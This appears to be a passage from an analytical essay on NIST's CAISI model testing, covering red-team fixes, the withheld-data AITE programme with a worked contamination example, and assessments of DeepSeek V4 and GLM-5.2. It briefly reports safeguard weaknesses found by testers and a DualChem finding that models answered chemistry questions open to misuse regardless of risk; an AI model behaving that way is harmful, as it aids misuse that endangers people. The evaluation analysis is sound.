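Without CAISI's test, OpenAI might have found the faults itself a week later, or an outside researcher might have reported them. In that case, the test only made the repair happen sooner. The value of the earlier repair depends on whether an attacker would have found the faults first, which nobody knows. The case for government testing is strongest if the testers found faults because they had skills or access that others lacked.

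Repairing a product also doesn't show that it has become safe. If a safeguard has 50 weaknesses and testers find two, 48 remain after the company fixes both. The evidence is better if testers return later and need much more effort to find another weakness. CAISI has built a system that measures this kind of effort. NIST reports that security benchmarks often overstate how robust models are against an attacker who adapts.

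A few successes can't show how often testing leads developers to fix faults. Suppose testing revealed 60 serious faults. Developers could publish the same few successes whether they had fixed all 60 or only 15, and a company has little reason to announce that it knew of a fault and left it alone. NIST describes its agreements as "driving voluntary product improvements", but without a count of faults found and repaired, outsiders can't tell how often the agreements lead to improvements.

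Successful repairs don't show that NIST's written guidance works, because the developers in these cases were responding to faults in their own products. OpenAI's competitors may have similar faults that nobody has tested for, and private findings don't automatically reach other developers. Those developers might benefit if CAISI turned what it learned into general advice.

### Withheld data and a public leaderboard

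In July 2026 NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation programme, which is much closer to its face recognition tests. The programme runs models on data that developers have never seen and publishes the results. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* explains that withholding the data is meant to prevent contamination, in which test questions end up in a model's training data and inflate its score.

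Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions, and a model can answer 60 per cent of new questions of that kind. If 50 of the benchmark's questions were in its training data and it memorised the answers, it gets those 50 right along with 60 per cent of the other 150. It scores

(50 + 0.60 × 150) / 200 = 140 / 200 = 70 per cent.

A rival that can answer 65 per cent of new questions but has never seen any of these would score about 65 per cent, so the weaker model would score higher. On a withheld test, the weaker model would score about 60 per cent and the rival about 65.

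Outside organisations can contribute data and a task, and developers can submit models. NIST (2026) says in its road map that contributors will learn how leading models perform on their problem without running the test themselves, and that developers will see how their model compares with others on the same data. The results are to include the model's name, its scores and the uncertainty in those scores, as NIST recommends in its testing guidance.

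The programme is still small, having started with three tests and results from one model. The first tasks involve interpreting images from quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, and the evaluation period was due to begin in August. NIST hopes eventually to have hundreds of tasks and datasets, but the pace depends on its capacity and on how many organisations take part. NIST's *FAQs* warn against assuming that a model will perform similarly on new tasks.

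These first tests therefore can't show whether a model is safe to release. Participation is also voluntary, so a developer that expects a poor result may stay away. A public leaderboard would put pressure on absent companies only if buyers asked why those companies were missing. Face recognition testing had an advantage here because government agencies were major customers and wanted the information that NIST's tests provided.

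Withheld data can also become less reliable with repeated use. A developer that submits 20 versions of a model and keeps the one with the best score is partly choosing the version that happens to suit those questions. NIST can reduce this problem by limiting submissions and replacing questions.

A benchmark's published findings can help developers even when its questions are withheld. In Scale AI's tests on its chemistry benchmark, DualChem, models often answered questions even after recognising that someone might misuse the answer. According to FedScoop, the models did not become more likely to refuse as the risk rose and the benefit fell. Developers can try to correct that pattern without knowing the questions.

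### The published tests of Chinese models

CAISI's most detailed published assessments of individual models are of Chinese ones, which has led to the charge that its choice of tests serves national policy. This is partly true, because national policy assigns it the work. NIST's list of CAISI's tasks under the AI Action Plan includes checking Chinese models for Communist Party talking points, but no equivalent check of American models for US government talking points. The centre is also meant to help "ensure U.S. dominance" of international standards, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

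The presentation can be one-sided too. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* announced that the Chinese company's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. Adoption is a fair subject for trade policy, but low adoption doesn't make a model dangerous. NIST also presented the rapid spread of Chinese models as a concern, even though it counted low adoption against DeepSeek.

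Supporters sometimes state the policy purpose openly. In a June 2026 letter, Senator Ted Budd asks the White House to let CAISI publish again, partly so that businesses can avoid unsafe Chinese products (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He also argues that open findings help other researchers, a benefit that would apply equally to findings about American models.

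CAISI's defence rests on its methods and on results that don't always favour American companies. NIST reports results for American and Chinese models in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4, using nine benchmarks across five subjects, including cybersecurity, software engineering and mathematics. Two of the benchmarks used withheld data, which makes it harder for either country's models to benefit from having seen the test questions in training. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models, but also called it the most capable Chinese model it had tested.

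The cost comparison was also mixed. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American model. DeepSeek was more cost-efficient on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53 per cent lower to 41 per cent higher. CAISI reported all seven results, although reporting only the two unfavourable ones would have made DeepSeek look expensive.

In its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to be probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out in June 2026. Tests of its safeguards and security gave mixed results, though NIST notes that it may resist some attacks better than other Chinese open-weight models.

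The choice of tests can still change the message. CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 was similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. It also reported that in cyber tasks GLM-5.2 was similar to Claude Opus 4.6, which was only about four months older. A politician could quote the first comparison to emphasise America's lead or the second to emphasise the Chinese threat.

Outsiders can also check much of this work. Anyone with enough computing power can download an open-weight model and run it on the public benchmarks, without an agreement with its developer. They can't repeat the tests on PortBench, the software engineering benchmark that CAISI built and keeps private. A sceptic could compare the public and private results to see whether Chinese models scored unusually badly on the private tests, although a model whose training data included the public test questions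 would show the same pattern.

The more serious imbalance is in what gets published. NIST made at least one exception to the reported June pause on publishing model reviews, also covered in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, when it released its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 17 July. These assessments include American models for comparison, but not the detailed results of CAISI's private tests of those models.

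Part of this difference has an innocent explanation. American developers give CAISI unreleased models and expect confidentiality in return, whereas CAISI can test an open-weight Chinese model without asking permission. But a buyer who reads only the published assessments will learn more about the faults of Chinese models than about those of American ones, and could mistake this difference in disclosure for a difference in safety.

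These tests of Chinese models also lack the private exchange that led OpenAI and Anthropic to make fixes. GLM-5.2's better resistance to some attacks doesn't show that Z.ai responded to CAISI's earlier criticism of DeepSeek, a different company. The assessments seem more likely to influence which models American businesses buy than how Chinese companies build them.
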